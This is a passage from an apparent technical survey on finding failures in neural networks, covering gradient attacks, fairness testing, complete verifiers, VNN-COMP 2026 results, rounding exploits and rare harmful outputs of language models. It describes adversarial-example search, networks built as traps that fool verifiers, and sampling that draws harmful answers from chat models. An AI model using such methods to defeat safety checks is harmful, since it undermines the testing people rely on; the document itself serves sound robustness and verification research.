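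These limits are much stricter than the 60,000 random tests per solver call in the first calculation, because the goals differ. A tester can reach 99 per cent of the inputs and still miss a failure that affects one in a billion. Most of the solvers in the previous sections search for a single failing input, and Böhme and Paul explicitly leave out techniques of that kind.

### Following the gradient

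A tester who has the weights can also use the gradient, which costs far less than solving and finds far more than random noise. The standard method for small perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a budget that lets each pixel change by at most ε, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the original label's score minus the highest rival score.
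3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers this difference.
4. Move any pixel that is now outside the budget, or outside the valid range of brightness, back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Run the network, and stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 2.
6. After a set number of steps, start again from a new random point.

The two-neuron network has the score 0.6 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and rejects an input when the score is negative. Suppose the search starts at the seed (0.5, 0.25), each input may change by up to 0.2, and each step changes both inputs by 0.1. Only the first neuron is on at the seed, so the score falls as x1 rises and x2 falls. The first step leads to (0.6, 0.15), where the score is 0.15. The second leads to (0.7, 0.05), where the score is −0.05, so the search finds a failure without a solver.

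PGD is fast because it moves every pixel in a useful direction at once. In the earlier example with 784 equally weighted pixels, random changes mostly cancelled out, while the gradient gave the worst case immediately. Computing a gradient takes roughly as long as running the network two or three times. If one run takes a millisecond, 40 steps take about 0.12 seconds.

However, PGD still depends on where it starts. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that its chance of success equals the share of starting points from which the gradient leads to a failure. PGD is therefore like random testing with a higher p and a longer time per try. If x2 stays at 0.25 and x1 ranges from 0 to 1, about 22 per cent of x1 values fail, but the gradient leads to a failure from 75 per cent of all x1 values. When each try takes 0.12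 seconds, a 60-second solver call saves time only if fewer than one try in 500 succeeds.

From the other 25 per cent of starting points, where x1 is below 0.25, PGD can't move because both ReLUs are off, which makes the score flat and the gradient zero. Other networks, such as one that rounds its input before using it, have masked gradients, which are zero or misleading even though failures lie nearby. Tjeng and colleagues note that several defences seemed successful until attackers found ways around this problem.

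PGD also struggles with discrete inputs, because a small step from 0 towards 1 in a one-hot category disappears when the tester rounds it. Constraints that link several inputs make the projection harder, because correcting one violation may create another. CaFA, the attack on tabular classifiers in the section on fairness, uses an SMT solver to correct these violations. Like random testing, PGD can't show that no failure exists, however many times it restarts.

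### What gradient attacks miss

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much PGD misses by comparing it with an exact search on classifiers of handwritten digits. The search used mixed-integer programming, which adds whole-number unknowns to linear programming. Here, those unknowns record whether each undecided ReLU is on or off. The table shows four networks with the same structure, each trained to resist changes of a different size. The exact search settled all 10,000 test images.

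| Permitted change ε | Wrong with no change | Wrong under PGD | Wrong under exact search | Average exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 7.3 s |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 5.1 s |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 5.1 s |

These percentages include images that the network misclassifies without any change, which makes PGD seem to come close in the first row. Among the images the network classifies correctly when unchanged, PGD missed 11 per cent of the vulnerable ones at ε = 0.1 and 43 per cent at ε = 0.4. It mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget. More restarts would probably have found some of these.

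The time needed for exact search also varied greatly. Another network had the same structure as those in the table but was trained on adversarial examples instead of with a method designed to make proofs easier. At ε = 0.1, the average search took 136 seconds instead of 3.5. Even with a limit of 20 minutes per image, the search could only narrow the true error rate to between 4.21 and 7.21 per cent. Most searches on this network were quick and a few were extremely long, so the average S can be a poor guide to the next call.

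Although these experiments are old and used small networks, they show why a PGD run that finds no adversarial examples is weak evidence of robustness, especially for large budgets.

### Better tests or more tests?

For fairness testing, researchers have compared random, gradient and symbolic searches directly. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main gradient method, ADF. ADF starts with a person from the data and considers counterparts who differ only in protected attributes, choosing the one whose output differs most from that person's. If both get the same label, ADF computes the gradient for each. It then takes every unprotected attribute whose gradient has the same sign for both, changes it by one unit, and checks again.

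Once ADF finds an unfairness witness, it searches nearby for more. It now favours the attributes with the smallest gradients, because changing them is least likely to make the two labels agree again.

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), a longer paper on ADF, compares it with AEQUITAS and the 2018 symbolic method. AEQUITAS begins with a random search, while the symbolic method solves for paths through a decision tree that approximates the network. On six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, ADF found on average 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS. However, the two didn't run the same number of tests, because a tool was allowed 1,000 more for each discriminatory input it found early on.

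The comparison with the symbolic method is fairer, because both methods had 500 seconds. ADF found on average 6.5 times as many discriminatory inputs. Its tests succeeded 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent for the symbolic method, so almost all of its advantage came from running more tests. The comparison used a reimplementation of the symbolic method, because the original code wasn't public.

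Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, gave four methods an hour each. Their own tool, ExpGA, starts with people for whom a protected attribute strongly affects the prediction. It then combines and mutates them, keeping those whose output changes most with that attribute. These are the results for a neural network that predicts income, with sex as the protected attribute:

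| Method | Tests in an hour | Share that found discrimination | Discriminatory inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEQUITAS (partly random) | 85,629 | 2.10% | 1,797 |
| Symbolic | 7,070 | 12.31% | 871 |
| ADF (gradient) | 116,119 | 21.51% | 24,974 |
| ExpGA (genetic) | 491,323 | 28.70% | 141,049 |

The symbolic method's tests were about six times as likely to succeed as AEQUITAS's, but each took about twelve times as long, so the method found half as many discriminatory inputs. Across all six combinations, AEQUITAS needed 0.70 to 6.53 seconds per discriminatory input and the symbolic method needed 0.77 to 6.12. ADF needed 0.14 to 0.60 seconds and ExpGA 0.03 to 0.13.

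Solving had little chance of beating random testing here, because discriminatory inputs were common. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) found in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* that between 0.7 and 9.7 per cent of randomly chosen starting inputs were already discriminatory, depending on the dataset and attribute. These rates are hundreds or thousands of times the break-even rate for a 60-second solver call.

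Ma and colleagues raised the average rate from 4.1 to 41.5 per cent with little extra computation. They trained a second model on data with altered protected attributes and started from inputs on which the two models disagreed. With these starting points, AEQUITAS found an average of 3,225 discriminatory inputs, up from 123 and close to ADF's original 3,621. The symbolic method's average rose only from 371 to 415. Much of ADF's lead over AEQUITAS may therefore come from better starting points.

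Later gradient methods mostly reduced the computation needed per test. EIDIG, introduced in *Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang), reuses gradient information from earlier steps. It found 19 per cent more discriminatory inputs than the best previous method and ran more than twice as fast. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the newest of these comparisons, replaced the gradient with a genetic search followed by random steps. On networks that a repair method called Faire had already made fairer, this tool found about three times as many discriminatory inputs as EIDIG in less than 1 per cent of the time. Both tools are fast search methods, and neither uses a solver.

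All these comparisons count discriminatory inputs, which favours methods that find one such input and then take many small steps around it. Thousands of neighbouring inputs may reveal the same fault. A tester who only wants to know whether a network is fair needs one discriminatory input or a proof that none exists, and the counts are a poor measure of how fast each method provides either.

### Cheap tests first

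The simplest way for a tester who doesn't know p to combine the methods is to run random tests for S seconds, then call the solver if they find nothing. If the call succeeds, the plan takes at most 2S seconds in total. When p is ten times the break-even point, it takes about S/10 seconds on average, because the random tests nearly always succeed early. At the break-even point, it takes S seconds on average, the same as either method alone.

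Current verifiers usually follow this order, with a gradient attack in place of random tests. The time saved depends on how often the network fails. For one small digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues' figures imply that running PGD first would have found failures on 903 of the 10,000 test images, saving only 9 per cent of the solver calls. The solver would still have had to examine the other 9,097 images, finding 71 more failures and proving the rest robust.

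Böhme and Paul choose more carefully when to switch methods. Their hybrid starts with random tests, records how long each new discovery takes, and switches to systematic testing when the next discovery is expected to take longer than a systematic test. With 1,000 equal groups and systematic tests that take five times as long as random ones, it should switch after finding 800 groups. In their simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat both.

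As with ordinary programs, the tester can fuzz a neural network until coverage stops rising, then use a solver only for the objectives that remain. The fuzzer can then use the solutions as new seeds. This also works for fairness. On the credit-risk network GC4, Fairify's solver found fairness violations that a search starting from existing people had missed. Once a solver has found one violation, small random steps from it can find others nearby with little computation.

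### Choosing a method for three models

For a small tabular classifier with 13 attributes, a few dozen neurons and available weights, testing a pair of people might take a millisecond. At the rates Ma and colleagues measured, random search should then find a witness in under a fifth of a second on average. If a few seconds of testing find nothing, the tester should soon turn to the solver. Fairify settled each region of GC4 in about a second, and with S = 1 the break-even point is one failure in 1,000 tests. The solver can also enforce rules about which people are valid and may prove the network fair.

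For an image classifier with available weights, PGD with many restarts is the best first choice. Random noise is useful mainly for estimating how often accidental changes cause errors. The tester can then give the images on which PGD found no failure to an exact solver, provided that most ReLUs can't switch within the perturbation budget. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, the solver took 3.5 seconds per image on a network with an average of 121 ReLUs that could switch, and 136 seconds on one with an average of 546. If the solver can't finish, the tester can report only that PGD found no failure on those images.

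The last case is a loan model that the tester can reach only through an online interface. Without the weights, the tester has no path conditions to solve and no exact gradient to follow. ExpGA still works if the interface returns probabilities. *MAFT* (2024) replaces EIDIG's gradient with an estimate, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals either. One way to estimate a gradient is to change each input slightly in turn, which takes 14 queries for 13 attributes but 3,073 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values.

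Slow queries can also make a solver worthwhile. If each query takes 0.2 seconds, a minute of computation takes as long as 300 queries, so it may be worth using a solver to find a promising test on a substitute model, such as a decision tree, before trying it on the real one. If the interface returns only labels, nothing indicates that a search is approaching a failure until the label changes. Random testing still works, and 15,000 independent queries without a failure, which take 50 minutes, show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability p is at most 2 in 10,000.

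## How large a network can be searched completely, and what does a proof cover?

If a solver proves that no input in a stated set causes a failure, the tester can stop searching that set. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either finds a failure or proves that none exists in the set. To do this, it has to account for every activation pattern that the inputs in the set can produce.

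### How many patterns occur

Each ReLU is on or off, so a network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N on/off patterns. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid each other, have 300 ReLUs each, so each has at most 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns.

Most of those patterns never occur. Suppose all 300 ReLUs were in the first layer and only two inputs could vary. Each ReLU would switch on or off across a straight line in the plane of inputs, and each region between the lines would have its own pattern. The kth line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, so it passes through at most k regions and cuts each in two. N lines therefore divide the plane, which starts as one region, into at most 1 + N(N + 1)/2 regions.

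With d inputs, the limit is C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d), where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i ReLUs out of N. For N = 300 this gives:

| Inputs that vary | Most patterns possible with one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 300 or more | 2 × 10^90 |

The limit only helps when few inputs vary. If all 784 pixels of a small image can change, it is no lower than 2^300.

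Deeper networks can have more regions, because each layer can divide every region left by the layer before. The ACAS Xu networks have six layers of 50 ReLUs, and 50 lines make at most 1,276 regions, so a two-dimensional slice could have up to 1,276^6, or about 4 × 10^18. The slices that Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped had far fewer, under 40,000 each, which a single layer of 300 ReLUs could produce. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that in networks with random weights, N ReLUs and d inputs, the average number of patterns grows no faster than roughly N^d, whatever the depth. It also found similar numbers in trained networks.

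A small perturbation budget reduces the number of possible patterns further, since most ReLUs can't switch within it. Listing the remaining patterns is still usually infeasible. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers, an average of 121 ReLUs could switch, which allows up to 2.7 × 10^36 patterns, so their exact search can't have checked them one by one.

### Why no method is fast on every network

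Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input meets a list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

The proof shows that a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. One can turn any such formula into a network with a single hidden layer:

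1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For each clause, add a neuron that is positive only when the clause is false. For "a or b or not c", the number of true parts is t = a + b + (1 − c), and the neuron is ReLU(1 − t). It equals 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true.
3. Define the first output as y1 = 1 minus the sum of these neurons. When every input is 0 or 1, y1 is at least 1 only if no clause is false.
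4. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, add two neurons for each variable x and compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output, y2, is the sum of these values over all the variables.

Some input then satisfies y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 if and only if the formula has a solution. Encoding a formula with n variables and m clauses takes m + 2n ReLUs.

The other half of the proof, that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, had a gap. An input is a list of real numbers, and the original argument didn't limit how many digits they might need. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the missing limit. A limit exists because writing down the activation pattern along with the input turns the problem into a linear program, and a linear program with a solution always has one made of reasonably short fractions. An earlier version, *Reachability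 Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), had already shown that the problem stays hard with one layer and simple requirements, so depth is not the source of the difficulty.

The result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Anyone can check a reported failure by running the network on that input, but no known method gives a short proof for every network that has no failures.

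### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't determine how long the hardest cases take. To get lower limits, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The network built above has m + 2n ReLUs, and the hardest formulas need only a fixed number of clauses per variable, so the number of ReLUs grows in proportion to n. If the hypothesis is true, the worst-case time of every complete verifier therefore grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

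In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input, and the proof checker Lean can verify a version of the proof. The method also counts a formula's solutions, which is harder than finding one.

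The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow sets out the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Results that assumed the hypothesis, including the exponential lower limit for verifiers, lose their support but may still be true. The NP-completeness proof stands because it never used the hypothesis. In a later post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow lists P versus NP, the question of whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method, among the problems that AI has not solved.

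The new method doesn't give testers a faster verifier either. Fortnow notes that it applies only to 3-SAT and its close relatives, because translating other NP problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network would probably add too many as well, since the formula would need many true-or-false variables to represent each number.

Even for 3-SAT, the gain is theoretical. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, which practical SAT solvers and some network verifiers use.

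### Bounds instead of lists

Complete verifiers save time by proving things about many patterns at once. The simplest way is to calculate a range for each neuron.

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections has h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the score s = 0.6 − h1 − 2·h2, and it accepts an input if s is at least 0. Suppose each input may differ by up to 0.05 from the seed (0.5, 0.25). Then x1 − x2 lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so h1 is always on, and x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.35 and −0.15, so h2 is always off. With only this one pattern to consider, the score is at least 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25, which proves that the network accepts every input in the region.

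With a budget of 0.16, x1 runs from 0.34 to 0.66 and x2 from 0.09 to 0.41. The sum inside h1 now lies between −0.07 and 0.57, and the sum inside h2 between −0.57 and 0.07, so either neuron could be on or off. The ranges give

s ≥ 0.6 − 0.57 − 2 × 0.07 = −0.11

This result is inconclusive. It doesn't mean that a failure exists, because the calculation combined the highest values of h1 and h2, which can't occur together. The first requires a low x2 and the second a high x2.

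Linear bounds keep track of such connections. If the sum z inside a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU's output is never above the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

For the two neurons this gives

h1 ≤ 0.89·(x1 − x2 + 0.07)

h2 ≤ 0.11·(x1 + x2 − 0.43)

Putting both into the formula for the score gives s ≥ 0.632 − 1.109·x1 + 0.672·x2. This bound is lowest at x1 = 0.66 and x2 = 0.09, where it is about −0.04. That is better than −0.11, but still inconclusive.

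The verifier now splits the problem into two cases according to whether h2 is on:

- If h2 is off, the score is 0.6 − h1, and h1 is at most 0.57. The score is at least 0.03.
- If h2 is on, x1 + x2 is at least 1. Since x2 is at most 0.41, x1 must be at least 0.59, and since x1 is at most 0.66, x2 must be at least 0.34. The difference x1 − x2 then lies between 0.18 and 0.32, so h1 is on throughout. The score is at least 0.6 − 0.32 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.14.

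Both bounds are positive, so the network accepts every input in the region. Only one of the two neurons needed splitting, because fixing h2 either fixed h1 as well or made its state irrelevant. In a larger network, one split can fix hundreds of other neurons in the same way.

The proof does not cover larger changes. With a budget of 0.2, the gradient search in the previous section found a failure at (0.7, 0.05).

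### Branch and bound

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this on each part until it has settled all of them or found a failure. In the worst case, it still ends up with 2^N parts. Its running time depends on how tight the bounds are and which neurons it splits first.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids splitting in a different way. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to differ from the correct value for its input. It then fixes these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after fixing it several times. Marabou is its successor.

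Another approach is to leave the splitting to a mixed-integer solver, as Tjeng and colleagues did. For each undecided ReLU, the tester adds an unknown a that must be 0 or 1, with these conditions:

```
h >= 0
h >= z
h <= u * a
h <= z - l * (1 - a)
```

The conditions force h to equal z when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. A ReLU that the bounds have already fixed doesn't need this unknown, so tighter bounds give the solver a smaller problem. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions reduce to the straight-line bound used above.

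ReluVal, another early tool, splits the input ranges instead of the neurons, which works well when the network has few inputs. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier today, passes linear bounds through the whole network on a graphics processor and uses the gradient to adjust their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. It can process many parts of a split problem at once, and it builds the conditions from each split into the bounds. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. When it finds an impossible combination of on and off neurons, it stores a rule that keeps it from trying that combination again.

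### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that 8 teams competed on 16 main sets of problems and 9 additional ones. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 main sets and 6 additional ones.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the rules and results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for correctly proving that the network meets the requirement or for finding a valid failure, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

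Of the 3,373 problems in the main sets, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94 per cent. In 1,982 of these it proved that no failure exists, and in the other 1,182 it found a failure. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

These are the winner's results on some of the sets:

| Problems | Parameters | Numbers that can vary | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
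|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
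| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

When Katz and colleagues first posed the ACAS Xu problems, solving one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, and the winning tool took about two seconds on many of them.

The number of parameters is again a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every problem on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62 per cent of those on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most ReLUs fixed. The winner also solved 20 of 21 problems on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of them built from transformer layers. Only five input values can vary in those problems.

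The overall figure of 94 per cent doesn't apply to networks in general. Nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's share is 91 per cent. Many of the image networks were trained in ways that make them easier to verify. But the people who submitted some of the image problems had removed the easiest cases.

In this competition, a fast attack could find most of the failures, and branch and bound mattered mainly for the proofs. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, runs a gradient attack, calculates linear bounds once, and stops if neither settles the question. It found 1,007 failures compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with 1,982. Part of the gap arose because it entered only 17 sets.

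### The transformer results

The two transformers in the competition are very small by current standards, with two or three layers. They classify small photographs and get about 60 per cent right. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a version that is easier to verify. The competition allowed each colour value to change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness.

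The tool ACT reported a proof for all 200 images and received full marks, although α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The designers had removed every image on which a strong gradient attack found a failure before they submitted the problems. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a failure, so a tool that answered "no failure" every time would also have scored 200. For up to 77 of these images, ACT's answer may be the only evidence. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as wrong. Its 200 proofs may still be correct, but the competition couldn't test them.

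Language models are far too large to search completely. In the competition's sentence-classification task, a separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies the sentence from those numbers.

### Proof, timeout and exhausted budget

When a verifier stops without a failure, the tester needs to know why it stopped.

| How the search ended | What it establishes |
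|---|---|
| The verifier settled every part of the region | No failure in that region, subject to the conditions below |
| The solver found no solution on one path | No failure on that path |
| The bounds were inconclusive | Nothing |
| The solver ran out of time | Nothing about the parts it hadn't settled |
| The tool used up its allowance of tests or paths | Nothing about the rest |

The fourth row is common on networks people would like to use. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5 per cent. The worst of the six networks labelled 85.4 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. The verifier proved 60.3 per cent robust and timed out on 14.3 per cent. The remaining 10.8 per cent or so were labelled correctly when unaltered but had a failure within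 the perturbation budget. Reporting only the 60.3 per cent would not distinguish images with a known failure from those the verifier could not settle.

A verifier tends to run out of time when the lowest score in the region is close to zero, so failures may be more common among the unsettled images than among the others.

The fifth row applies to concolic tools and fuzzers. PyCT's unsuccessful search of the credit-risk network GC4 ended this way.

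### The region and the requirement

A proof covers only the inputs and the requirement in the formula, which can be narrower than the problem's description suggests. One set of competition problems concerns object recognition by an indoor robot whose camera moves slightly. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems. However, the movements are as small as 10^−5 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, and a proof for a movement that small covers much less than the shaking of a real robot.

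For sentence classifiers, choosing the region is harder still. The classifiers' intended uses include recognising medical questions and recognising when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each such sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning, converted them all to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. The verifier then had to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

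A proof covers a box that contains all the variations the designers generated and everything between them. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The winner found failures in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but without further work a tester can't tell how many of those failures a user could trigger by typing.

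### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Near 100 million, the 32-bit numbers that many networks use are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 100 million gets 100 million again. If a neuron adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order, the result is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, the result is 1, which is correct. The same network can therefore give different outputs on two machines that add in different orders.

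In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran a complete verifier on a trained network, then efficiently found inputs on which the real network violated robustness properties that the verifier had reported as proven. They also designed networks whose structure and weights cause an incomplete verifier, a type that may answer "unknown", to give wrong results.

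Some verifiers allow for their own rounding, so that their bounds are guaranteed to contain the network's exact output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough, because the deployed network produces a rounded output that depends on the machine and may vary from run to run. To show this, they built networks whose behavior depends on how the machine adds numbers or how precisely it stores them. A designer could do the same with the neuron above by making the label depend on whether it returns 0 or 1. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also argue that bounding the deployed network's output takes considerably more computation.

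How much this matters depends on where the network came from. Szász and colleagues designed their networks as traps, which are a serious concern for anyone verifying a network from an untrusted source. For an ordinary network, a safety margin removes much of the problem. The lowest score in the worked example was 0.03, and rounding errors in such a small calculation are around 10^−7, so a tester could require a score of at least 0.001 instead of 0 and still get the proof. Larger networks accumulate larger errors, so the tester would have to calculate the margin rather than guess it.

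The competition's organisers also had to allow for rounding. In 2026 they checked every reported failure by running the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output broke the requirement, the tool got the full 10 points and the failure could refute another tool's proof. If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking the requirement, the tool still got 10 points, but the failure couldn't refute a proof. Two tools could therefore give opposite answers to the same problem and both get full points.

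### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. The winner had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. These counts include reported failures with a missing or invalid input, and Agate's developer attributes part of its total to a late bug that corrupted its reported failures. A wrongly reported failure is easy to catch by running the network on the reported input, but a false proof is harder to catch because somebody has to find a failure that it supposedly rules out.

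Two sets of problems exist for this purpose. For the first, Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers and turned them into networks, using a construction much like the one above. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and half of them have solutions. Four tools solved all 100 problems correctly, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

The second set, SoundnessBench, contains networks with hidden failures that its designers chose because gradient attacks have difficulty finding them. α,β-CROWN found failures in 45 of the 60 problems and proved 14 safe, and the organisers marked its remaining answer as wrong. Vibecheck found 39 failures. SuperSimple, which depends on a gradient attack, found none, and N2v, which also uses one, found 14. These results show that a complete verifier can find dozens of failures where a standard attack finds few or none. Because of how the failures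 were chosen, the results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary networks.

A tool can score well in the competition without proving its answers. SobolBox only samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, and it answers "no failure" if none of the outputs it finds break the requirement. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 correct answers of this kind. On the image generator set, two of its answers were wrong.

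Random tests can help catch a faulty verifier. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares each neuron's value with the range it calculated for that neuron. A single value outside its range proves the calculation is wrong.

### Certificates that anyone can check

A better remedy is for the verifier to output its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For branch and bound, this proof, called a certificate, lists the splits and gives a reason why each part contains no failure.

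The reasons can be very short. In the worked example, when h1 and h2 are both on, the score is 2.6 − 3·x1 − x2, so a failure would require 3·x1 + x2 > 2.6. In the region, x1 ≤ 0.66 and x2 ≤ 0.41. Multiplying the first limit by 3 and adding the second gives 3·x1 + x2 ≤ 2.39, so this part contains no failure. Its certificate needs only the two multipliers, 3 and 1. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

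A program can check the certificate by multiplying, adding and comparing exact fractions, and confirming that the splits cover every case. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code, whereas the verifier that found the proof may have many thousands. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to a simplex-based verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

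A certificate can be enormous, because if the search splits a problem into a million parts, the certificate must include a proof for each part. Nobody knows how to guarantee a short certificate for every safe network. A certificate also confirms only that the conclusion follows from the formula. If the formula leaves out rounding, describes too small a region, or contains the wrong requirement, the certificate will still pass the check.

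## How are rare failures of large language models found?

Large language models are too big for the verifiers in the previous section, and they answer so many prompts that even a very rare failure happens often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in ten million messages happens about 250 times a day.

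If a model misbehaves on 1 in 10 million prompts, a developer who tries 5,000 test prompts before release has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing the behaviour at all. A 95 per cent chance takes about 30 million prompts, and somebody has to judge every answer. If all 5,000 tests pass, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 6 in 10,000 (the rule of three). At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that rate would still allow 1.5 million failures a day. The limit also holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones that users send.

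Language models add a second source of chance. A chatbot normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities that the network computes, so the same prompt can get a thousand safe answers and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open chat models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it picked tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries to 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

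Another language model judged these answers, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could matter. If a judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would report a harmful answer to about 63 per cent of the requests even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge used here was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Why solving is out of reach

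The transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters and were already hard for verifiers. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion, roughly 100,000 times as many, with attention in every layer. It also runs once for each token it generates, and each run depends on the tokens before it, so a formula for a 500-token answer would need 500 linked copies of the network.

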